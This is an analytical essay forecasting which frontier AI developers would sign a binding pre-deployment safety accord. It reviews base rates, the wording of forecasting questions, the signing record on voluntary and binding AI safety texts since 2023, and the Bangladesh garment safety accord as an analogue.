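# Forecasting Which Frontier AI Developers Would Sign a Binding Pre-Deployment Safety Accord

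## The question and how to word it

The question is which frontier AI developers would sign an accord with binding safety duties before each model release, if someone offered them one, and when they would sign. An accord here is one text that several developers sign, and a frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The forecast covers five American developers, called the core five: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX now owns, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

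A pre-deployment obligation is a duty that a developer must meet before releasing a model, such as giving it to an outside tester or holding it back if the measured risk exceeds a stated level. Developers already take some of these steps voluntarily. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examine models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing deals with it, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported. A presidential order followed in June. TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* describes the government as "more or less demanding" access for 30 days before release, while *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls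 the regime voluntary. Neither arrangement is a binding accord. Each CAISI deal has only two parties, and observers disagree about how far the order compels developers.

Governments have the most obvious use for a forecast of signatories. A ministry choosing between drafting a statute and convening companies to sign an accord might decide differently if it expected one signature rather than five. Developers need the same forecast about each other, because a company that alone accepts a month of outside testing gives its rivals a month's lead. A campaign group has to decide where to push, and it would need a different campaign if nobody had written a text than if one company was refusing to sign an existing one.

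### Reference classes, base rates and scores

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the one they are forecasting. To forecast whether a developer will sign, they might use every multi-company safety text it has been offered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer was offered eight and signed six. The base rate, which is the share of cases in the class in which the event happened, is then 75%. The choice of class can change the base rate considerably. If only two of the eight texts carried a penalty and the developer signed one of them, the narrower class gives 50%, but with only two cases, one different decision would have made it 0% or 100%.

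The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a developer will sign, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it signs and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score is only useful if everyone agrees afterwards whether the outcome was 1 or 0, and most of the effort in wording a question goes into securing that agreement.

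### A scale of bindingness

Companies use "commitment" for texts ranging from declarations of values to something close to law. The table ranks six kinds of commitment roughly by what an outsider can do to a developer that breaks one.

| Kind of text | What can happen after a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Criticism, if anyone can show a breach at all | Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) |
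| Public pledge without penalty | Political and reputational pressure | White House Accord (September 2026) |
| Published company policy | The same pressure, with more specific promises to point to | A developer's own safety framework |
| Contract with a court or arbitrator behind it | The other party claims damages or an order | An agreement among developers with an arbitration clause |
| Code tied to a statute | A regulator acts under the statute | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
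| Statute | A regulator or court acts, whether or not the developer ever agreed | The EU's AI Act |

The Dumfries House Principles are a typical example of the weakest kind. King Charles presented them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after talks that included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes their aim as "not to prescribe a regulatory system". According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026), they leave absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems to a future international agreement.

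In a pledge, companies promise to do particular things. All of the core five signed the White House Accord, a single page on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which Donald Trump called "morally binding". An analysis on Mondaq notes that it has no penalties, no supervising agency and no rule about who qualifies as an auditor. Firm wording doesn't make up for these gaps. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the companies as saying they are "committed to doing this", but Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that they still define the scope of their own oversight. The published text also doesn't require any release to wait for an audit.

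Companies may also stop honoring voluntary pledges when the government that obtained them leaves office. After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to the Biden administration, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. That doesn't mean they abandoned their commitments, but a contract would bind them whether or not they commented.

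A published company policy is harder to rank. It looks weaker than a joint pledge because the developer can rewrite it alone at any time. But it tends to contain specific tests and thresholds, and critics can check the developer's conduct against those more easily than against a promise of robust controls. Swapping the two rows would not change any forecast here, because neither kind of commitment is binding.

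A text, such as a contract, is binding if someone other than the signatory can enforce it against the signatory through a court, an arbitrator or a regulator. A code tied to a statute is less clear-cut, because developers choose whether to sign the code but a regulator imposes any fine under the statute. The code still counts as binding, since the regulator can penalise a signatory for neglecting the duty it spells out. A statute binds most firmly, but it matters least to a forecast of signatures because it applies without anyone signing it.

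### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, makes this distinction harder to maintain. It can act against companies that mislead consumers, and a company that promises outside testing and then skips it has arguably misled them. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* set out the case for FTC enforcement in July 2023, four days after seven companies made their pledges at the Biden White House. Under that argument, it doesn't matter whether the promise appeared in a privacy policy or a blog post. The precedents include numerous FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two schemes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC has also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own principles. The agency considers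 the net impression on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording protects a company only partly, and state authorities have nearly identical powers.

The doctrine has limits. The FTC's test requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material to the consumer's decision (Mondaq, *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, 2026). Someone choosing a chatbot to help with email may not care whether an outside laboratory tested it for advice on pathogens. The International Center for Law & Economics cited the same requirement when it doubted that the FTC could reach the major AI providers under a proposed policy on accuracy, which is a different subject. Most of the agency's privacy cases also end in settlements, according to the 2023 article, so judges have few chances to rule.

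The threat is real. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. By late October 2026 the FTC was investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

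For a forecasting question, an ordinary pledge should nevertheless count as non-binding. Under this doctrine the FTC punishes misleading statements, so a developer can end its duty by openly announcing that it will stop the testing, which would not release it from a contract. Also, if exposure to the FTC were enough, nearly every specific public promise by an American company would be binding, and the term would no longer distinguish one promise from another. The answer changes if the drafters give the FTC a formal role. The agency already administers a safe-harbour programme under the children's online privacy law, and an accord inside a programme like that would be a code tied to a statute. Forecasters should still consider the FTC when judging pledges, since company lawyers probably will, and a specific promise gives them more to worry about than a vague one.

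### Who counts, and what counts as signing

A description such as "leading AI companies" invites disputes over who counts. Tom's Hardware included Microsoft, but not Meta, in "all five major frontier labs." Ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration of 9 November 2026. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists them, and they include Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia, but only Anthropic and OpenAI from the core five. "Ten AI companies signed" and "two of the five signed" are therefore both true. Naming the companies in the question avoids this problem, but the question would still cover the same five even if a newcomer, or Microsoft, overtook one of them before the deadline.

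The count excludes chipmakers. This leaves out Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord and which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) includes among six "US AI companies". Nvidia mainly sells processors, and a rule that delays a model's release would presumably cost it much less than it would cost the model's developer, so its signature is weak evidence about whether developers would sign.

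xAI needs a rule about corporate structure. News reports in September had Musk signing the accord for xAI; when officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House listed SpaceX instead, as CNA (2026) reported. A question that accepted only the name "xAI" could fail on a technicality. The sensible rule is to accept a signature from the developer, its parent or its successor, provided that the duties reach the unit that trains and releases the models. The same rule covers Google and Google DeepMind.

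Signing means that a person with authority to commit the company puts their name to the final text. Attending a meeting about it doesn't count. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir came to the White House meeting and left without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Endorsing the text or helping to write it doesn't count either, and press reports don't reliably distinguish these from signing. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" of the Dumfries House Principles that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the same principles as "developed with" the companies.

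Some developers will sign only part of the accord, as xAI did when it accepted only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code. A partial signature should count if the signed part contains a binding pre-deployment obligation. The same test should apply to reservations, by which a signatory excludes or reinterprets a clause. If a developer signs but declares that the testing duty doesn't cover models it uses only inside the company, the signature counts because the duty still applies to public releases. The signature doesn't count if the developer declares that it regards the duty as advisory and the accord's terms allow such a declaration.

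A developer that does everything a statute requires but signs no accord does not count as a signatory. This will seem wrong to someone who cares mainly about safety, because the statute may achieve more than any accord. But a question about signatures can't also measure compliance, which needs a separate question.

The question's deadline has to apply to the act of signing. Agreements often stay open to new signatories for a long time. Apple and Palantir joined the 2023 commitments after the initial group, and the Paris Call remains open to Google and Meta, which had not signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Duties can also begin after signing. The companies that signed at the White House in September gave themselves until 31 December to hire an external auditor.

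Even a simple count of companies needs a source named in advance. The Canadian prime minister's office listed ten companies for the Paris Call, while the French presidency counted seven participants, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French may have been counting those who joined the meeting. The answer to a question about "at least eight companies" would have depended on which source was used. The text must also be public, because nobody can check a secret document for a binding duty. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported on federal rules for frontier models that outsiders could not read.

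### Three quantities

People who ask "will the labs sign?" may have any of three quantities in mind: the chance that an accord opens for signature (that its final text exists and developers can sign it), the chance that a given developer signs if one does, and the number of signatories. The first two combine by multiplication:

P(developer signs) = P(accord opens) × P(developer signs, given that it opens)

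If, to use invented figures again, an accord has a 20% chance of opening and each of the five developers would then have a 60% chance of signing, each developer's overall chance of signing is 12%. A forecaster who says 12% and one who says 60% may therefore agree, because the first is giving the overall chance and the second is giving the chance if an accord opens.

The expected number of signatories is the sum of the five developers' individual chances of signing, which is 3 if the accord opens and 0.6 overall. If the developers decided independently, the chance that all five would sign an open accord would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they all made the same decision, that chance would be 60%, and there would be either zero or five signatories, even though the expected number would still be 3. A forecast of the number therefore needs an estimate of how much the decisions depend on one another,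 which can't be worked out from the five separate chances.

The chance that a company signs an accord if it opens for signature can also mislead. Drafters commonly negotiate with companies first and open a text once they expect signatures. At the White House in September, for example, the companies signed on the day Trump published the document. Accords that open are therefore disproportionately ones that somebody was ready to sign. A campaign group that writes a stringent text without negotiating with companies and posts it online should expect fewer signatures than this conditional chance suggests.

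### A model question

With these choices made, the question for the core five reads:

> Will a binding accord with at least one pre-deployment obligation open for signature to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in 2027? If so, which of the five will have signed it by 31 December 2027, and how many?

The following rules go with it:

- A government, an international body or at least one of the five must have put the text forward, and the text must be public. A revised version of an older text counts only if developers have to sign afresh.
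- A signature counts even if the accord takes effect later, or only once enough others have signed. It doesn't count if the developer withdraws it before the deadline.
- The list of signatories that the accord's host publishes settles the matter. If there is no such list, the developer's own announcement does.
- If several accords qualify, the one with the most signatures from the five decides the count. If none opens, the number is zero and the five questions about individual developers are void, so nobody receives a Brier score for them.

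Small edits to this wording change the answer substantially. Say that in mid-2027 all five developers sign a new White House text promising outside testing before every release, with no penalty and no agency to enforce it. The count would be zero under the model question, but five if the question left out the word "binding".

If the question kept the word "binding" but dropped the starting date of 1 January 2027, the EU's code of practice would qualify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI's signature on the safety chapter counts under the rule for partial signatures, so the answer would already be four when forecasting began.

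## What developers have signed since 2023

Since 2023, convenors have invited frontier developers to sign six prominent AI safety texts. Only the EU's code of practice binds its signatories, and the tables below include it for comparison. The other five are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, the White House Accord of September 2026, the Paris Call of November 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. A forecast about a binding accord has to start from this mostly voluntary record because developers have rarely had the chance to sign anything stronger.

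| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Took part |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Not named |
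| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Took part |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Took part |
| Mistral (France) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| Zhipu (China) | No | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba (China) | No | No | No | No | No | Not named |

A "No" means only that the company's name isn't on the list. The company may have refused or never been asked. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments at the White House in July 2023. Musk had announced xAI nine days earlier, and it had no model to test. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, but xAI was not among them.

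### What the texts require before a release

| Text | Convenor | Duty before a release | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Biden administration | Internal and external security testing | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments | Assess severe risks, and don't release if they stay above the company's own limits | No penalty |
| EU code of practice | European Commission | Assess and reduce severe risks | Fines under the AI Act |
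| White House Accord | Trump administration | None tied to a release | No penalty |
| Paris Call | French presidency | None tied to a release; disclosure of known risks and some outside evaluation | No penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles | King Charles and the Ditchley Foundation | None | No penalty |

The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise about releases in any of the voluntary texts. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agrees to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. It commits not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also had to publish a safety framework explaining these measures before the next AI summit, which France hosted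 in February 2025.

That comes close to the pre-deployment obligation in the model question, and all of the core five signed it. But each company sets its own thresholds (with "input from trusted actors"), measures its own models against them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company could sign in good faith and still expect never to have to delay a release against its own judgment.

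The White House Accord is weaker on this point, despite coming more than two years later. Besides the internal controls, outside auditor and board oversight, it asks for an internal team to check the controls, Infosecurity Magazine reports. However, no release has to wait for any of these checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as agreeing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is only slight evidence that they would tolerate a binding version, because "may" does not commit them to supporting one.

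The Paris Call gives governments a larger role. Its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with their existing arrangements, so a developer that already lets outsiders test its models would have to change very little. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained it lacks teeth.

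The Dutch government's list of Paris signatories gives a third count, alongside the Canadian and French ones. It names nine companies and omits Japan's Sakana AI, which appears on the Canadian list given in Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). It also names nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six on the Canadian list. These differences don't change the result for the core five.

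It is doubtful that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, named Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose people worked on the text. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) states that there is no list of signatories. This claim comes from a small outlet and conflicts with press reports of "signatories", but it fits the foundation's own description of people who took part. The table therefore records only participation. Some of the content could matter in a later, more binding agreement, such as the principle that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms",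 quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Summit declarations and Chinese texts

Governments signed the other well-known documents from the international AI summits, so these give a forecaster no company signatures to count. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 had 28 signatories and concentrated on safety. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 instead stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reported, and this matches the Trump administration's position. The change of emphasis suggests that the summits are less likely to produce a binding accord than they seemed in 2024.

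Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories at Seoul. The table's apparent refusals by DeepSeek and Alibaba are misleading, because Chinese developers have mostly had their own text. In December 2024 an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. None of the core five signed these commitments, and nobody would read that as hostility to safety. A Chinese company's absence from a Western list should be read with the same caution.

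### Testing agreements with governments

Developers have also made individual agreements with government testing institutes. Unlike most of the joint texts, these agreements let an outsider examine the model before its public release, though they aren't accords.

On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI became the first developers to sign memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

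Google and xAI didn't follow until the May 2026 round, 21 months later, which brought the total from two of the core five developers to four. Meta wasn't part of that round.

The British government signed broader memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. They cover matters such as public services and scientific research, as well as cooperation with the AI Security Institute, the British testing body. None requires a company to hold back a release.

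The announced terms of the American agreements also let an institute report a dangerous result to the developer but give it no power to stop the launch. The agreements are therefore good evidence that most of these companies will accept outside testing, but only weak evidence that they would accept an outside veto. Agreements signed since the presidential order of June 2026 are harder to interpret, because a company may only be formalizing what the administration already expects of it.

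### Signing rates

The voluntary signing rates below cover four of the six texts. They exclude the EU's code because it has legal force, and the Dumfries House Principles because they have no reliable list of signatories.

| Developer | Signed, out of four | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 100% | 83% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 100% | 83% |
| Google | 3 | 75% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | 75% | 67% |
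| xAI | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 3 | 75% | 67% |
| Amazon | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Zhipu | 1 | 25% | 33% |

The adjusted rate uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples. It adds one imaginary signature and one imaginary refusal to the record:

adjusted rate = (signatures + 1) / (texts + 2)

For Anthropic this gives 5/6, or 83%. The rule prevents a forecast of 100%, which four signatures wouldn't justify. The larger problem is that the rule doesn't account for the fifth text being binding, unlike the first four.

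The core five gave 16 of a possible 20 signatures, or 80%. The White House got nine out of ten across its two texts, the British and South Korean governments jointly got five out of five, and the French presidency got two out of five.

Individual companies' rates depend on small decisions about what to count. If xAI's absence in 2023 is excluded because the company barely existed then, its raw rate rises from 50% to 67%, and the White House's record becomes nine out of nine. If participation in the Dumfries House talks counted as a signature, Google would rise to 80%, while Meta would fall to 60% and xAI to 40%. Anthropic and OpenAI stay at the top in every case.

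The 80% is also less well supported than twenty decisions would suggest, because they come from only four events and companies watch each other. All five signed at Seoul and again at the White House in 2026, and all but xAI signed in 2023. The Paris Call is the only voluntary text that substantially split the core five, so much of what we can learn from the record about their differences depends on why Google, Meta and xAI didn't sign it.

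### Why five signed in Washington and two in Paris

The most important difference is probably the American government's position. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, according to Stanciuc, but the United States didn't sign. An American company that signed was therefore endorsing government oversight in a foreign declaration that its own government hadn't signed. At the White House, the incentives favored signing because the president was asking in person, the duties were light, and a missing chief executive would have been conspicuous. Zuckerberg then praised the fact that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment.

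The Seoul commitments fit this explanation. The US government supported the Seoul process in 2024, and all five signed, even though the convenors were also foreign and the wording on releases was tougher than anything in the Paris Call. This suggests a foreign convenor isn't an obstacle in itself.

Microsoft fits this pattern much less well. It did not sign the Accord in September but signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. If Washington's attitude alone determined who signed, none of the three would have signed the Paris Call.

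The content may also have mattered. Under the Accord, each company designs its own controls and chooses its own auditor, while the Paris Call brings in standards and oversight from national authorities. A company that expects to disagree with European regulators has some reason not to promise strict compliance with whatever standards they recognise. This might explain the absence of Meta, which had already declined to sign the EU's code, but not so well that of Google, which had signed it. The Paris Call also has a passage on the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That might have put off Meta, which has released many such models, but Mistral and Hugging Face depend on them far more and both signed.

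Some companies' absence may also have a more mundane explanation. The Paris Call is still open, and a company's lawyers may need more time than Macron's deadline allowed. Apple joined the 2023 White House commitments a year after the first seven companies. It is unclear whether the French presidency asked xAI. About 50 people joined the discussions, and the executives Stanciuc names came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, all of which signed. If some of the missing companies never received a serious invitation, the 40% reflects who was invited as much as who was willing to sign.

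A single text that only some developers signed can't show which of these explanations is right. A forecaster should first ask whether the US government backs a proposed accord. If it does, the voluntary record supports a starting estimate of around 90% for the core five, before any reduction for binding terms. If the accord comes from elsewhere and the US government isn't involved, the Paris figure of 40% is a better starting point, but it deserves low confidence because it is based on one afternoon in November.

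### Why the rates are too high

Convenors invite likely signers and tend to open a text for signature only once they expect signatures. This can inflate signing rates, and a small calculation shows by how much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments draft ten accords. Four of the core five companies would sign each of the first four drafts, but only one would sign each of the other six. Officials sound out the companies, quietly drop the six unpopular drafts, and hold signing ceremonies for the rest. The public record then shows 16 signatures out of a possible 20, or 80%. Across all ten drafts, the companies were willing to sign in 22 of 50 cases, or 44%. A forecaster who relied on the public record would overestimate their willingness to sign by 36 percentage points and could not detect the error from that record.

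Officials also rewrite drafts instead of dropping them. The Ditchley Foundation worked out the Dumfries House text in confidential talks with the people who would later be associated with it. LaCasse reports that King Charles spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Participants in talks like these can get a sentence they object to changed, so their objection never appears in the record as a refusal. The Paris Call's qualifications around outside testing seem to have come from a similar process, though only the negotiators know who asked for them.

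Some signatures also commit a company to little that is new, because it has already done what the text requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework before the Seoul summit, so their promise there to publish one was mostly a promise to keep it. Meta and xAI had more left to do, so their Seoul signatures are somewhat better evidence that they are willing to take on a new duty.

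The inflation can't be measured directly because nobody publishes the abandoned drafts. Macron went ahead with the Paris Call without Google, Meta or the American government, which suggests that his office filtered its text less than the White House did. Signing rates are more accurate when the convenor is willing to risk embarrassing refusals. But the Paris Call's drafters had still softened the wording, so 40% may still be too high for a demanding text.

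### Whether signatories did what they promised

The Seoul commitments allow the best check on follow-through because each company had to publish a document by a fixed date. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

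Ten of the twelve were among the first 16 signatories at Seoul, so 63% of that group had published a policy. That share could include late policies, because the edition appeared ten months after the deadline. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, aren't on the list. Four more companies have joined the commitments since 2024. Even if Magic and Nvidia are both among those four, the share is only 12 out of 20, or 60%.

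METR also records what each policy contains, and the numbers fall when the test gets closer to the actual promise. Of the 16 original signatories:

- ten had published a policy;
- eight had a policy with both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment;
- six had a policy that also included conditions for halting development.

The Seoul text calls for all of these things, so by METR's reading, fewer than half of the original signatories had put the whole central promise in writing.

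All of the core five had published a policy, compared with five of the other eleven original signatories. Four of the core five had all the elements listed above, while xAI's policy had thresholds and conditions for halting deployment but no conditions for halting development. The companies that matter most to this forecast seem to take a specific, public and checkable promise fairly seriously, even without a penalty. But publishing a policy is easier than following it, and METR's count shows only which companies have promised to hold back a dangerous model, not whether they would do so with a competitor about to launch.

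Later counts will be less informative about voluntary promises than the December 2025 count. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes one now is keeping its Seoul commitment or obeying the law.

The White House Accord had no dates at all when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026 they met administration officials and agreed on some, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

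- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January 2027, an independent committee of each board is to meet and review compliance with the Accord.

The companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Unless someone can enforce the deadlines, they are not binding in the sense the model question requires.

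They are still useful to a forecaster. A company can announce that it has appointed an auditor, and a journalist can check this. The first deadline falls one day before the model question's period begins. If one of the five has hired no auditor by then, or has hired a firm with no experience of testing models, that would be better evidence about its attitude to a binding duty than its signature in September.

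## How binding terms change who signs

Since 2023, the core five have signed voluntary texts 80% of the times they could have. A binding text should attract fewer signatures. A drop of a quarter would lower the rate to 60%, while a drop of three quarters would lower it to 20%. Two cases are the most useful for estimating the drop. The EU invited AI developers to sign a code backed by a statute, and competing clothing companies signed a safety contract that trade unions could enforce through arbitration.

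### The EU's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the AI Act duties it covers began to apply. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), the transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of these models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few companies that make the most advanced ones.

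The safety chapter is the part that resembles a pre-deployment obligation. A developer that signs it writes a framework for managing severe risks, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if the assessed risk is within that level. It also reports on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and brings in outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The developer sets its own limits, as under the Seoul commitments, but here a regulator reads its reports.

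In return, signatories get an easier relationship with that regulator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that they can rely on the code to show they comply with the AI Act, and that the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

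OpenAI announced on 11 July that it would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, and Anthropic followed on 21 July. Google announced on 30 July and xAI a day later, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August, and Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies.

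Meta had refused on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. If he meant this literally, Meta objected to taking on more than the statute required, which is what most proposals for a binding accord would ask of it. xAI's objections were narrower. It called parts of the code outside the safety chapter "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach, but it accepted the safety chapter. Its partial signature is therefore better evidence about a safety accord than it first appears.

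By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Accexible, a small company on the European Commission's August 2025 list, was no longer included. All four frontier developers remained, although the Commission lets any signatory withdraw at any time. Meta was still not on the list.

Four of the core five therefore signed a binding text with a safety duty. That is 80%, the same as their rate for voluntary texts, so the discount for binding terms is zero. If only full signatures count, the rate is 60% and the discount is 25%. The companies signed without the American government's support. Bertuzzi reports that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This makes Washington's absence a weaker explanation for the three missing signatures in Paris.

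The code is only a partial analogue, though, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, while an ordinary contract binds only those that sign it. Meta refused the code and kept its duties under the Act, but lost a convenient way of proving that it met them. For the other four, signing probably reduced their legal costs. An accord without a statute behind it would not offer that saving, so the discount for that kind of accord should be larger than one based on the code.

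### An accord among clothing companies

The Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety was not backed by a statute. It began to take shape in February 2010, after a fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in Dhaka killed 21 workers. That April, labour groups published proposals that contained many of its provisions. In December, another fire killed 29 workers at the That's It Sportswear factory, which made clothes for Gap, PVH (the owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger) and several other American companies. Unions and labour groups then negotiated with buyers over an agreement on independent inspections and repairs. Two of those groups, Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, later published a chronology, *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013).

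PVH signed on 15 March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed on 14 September. A minimum-participation clause prevented the programme from starting until at least four major buyers had joined. Gap had contributed to the text but announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) attributes this to Gap's unwillingness to make its commitments binding.

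A fire at the Tazreen Fashion factory killed at least 112 people on 24 November 2012, but nobody else signed the agreement. It still had two signatories when the Rana Plaza building collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people.

Brands and unions met five days after the collapse. On 5 May the unions issued a revised text and gave companies until 15 May to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost forty companies followed within days. *After Rana Plaza* (Reinecke and Donaghey, 2015) dates H&M's signature to 15 May. The formal signing was on 23 May.

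| Date | Companies signed up |
|---|---|
| April 2013, before the collapse | 2 |
| 23 May 2013 | 40 to 43 |
| 4 July 2013 | 67 |
| July 2015 | 220 |
| 2018 (renewed accord) | More than 190 |
| September 2026 (successor accord) | 300 |

The May 2013 figure is a range because the International Accord's official history, *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, gives 40 initial brands and Partners for Dignity & Rights counts 43. The later figures come from the official history, except the one for July 2013, which comes from the labour groups' chronology.

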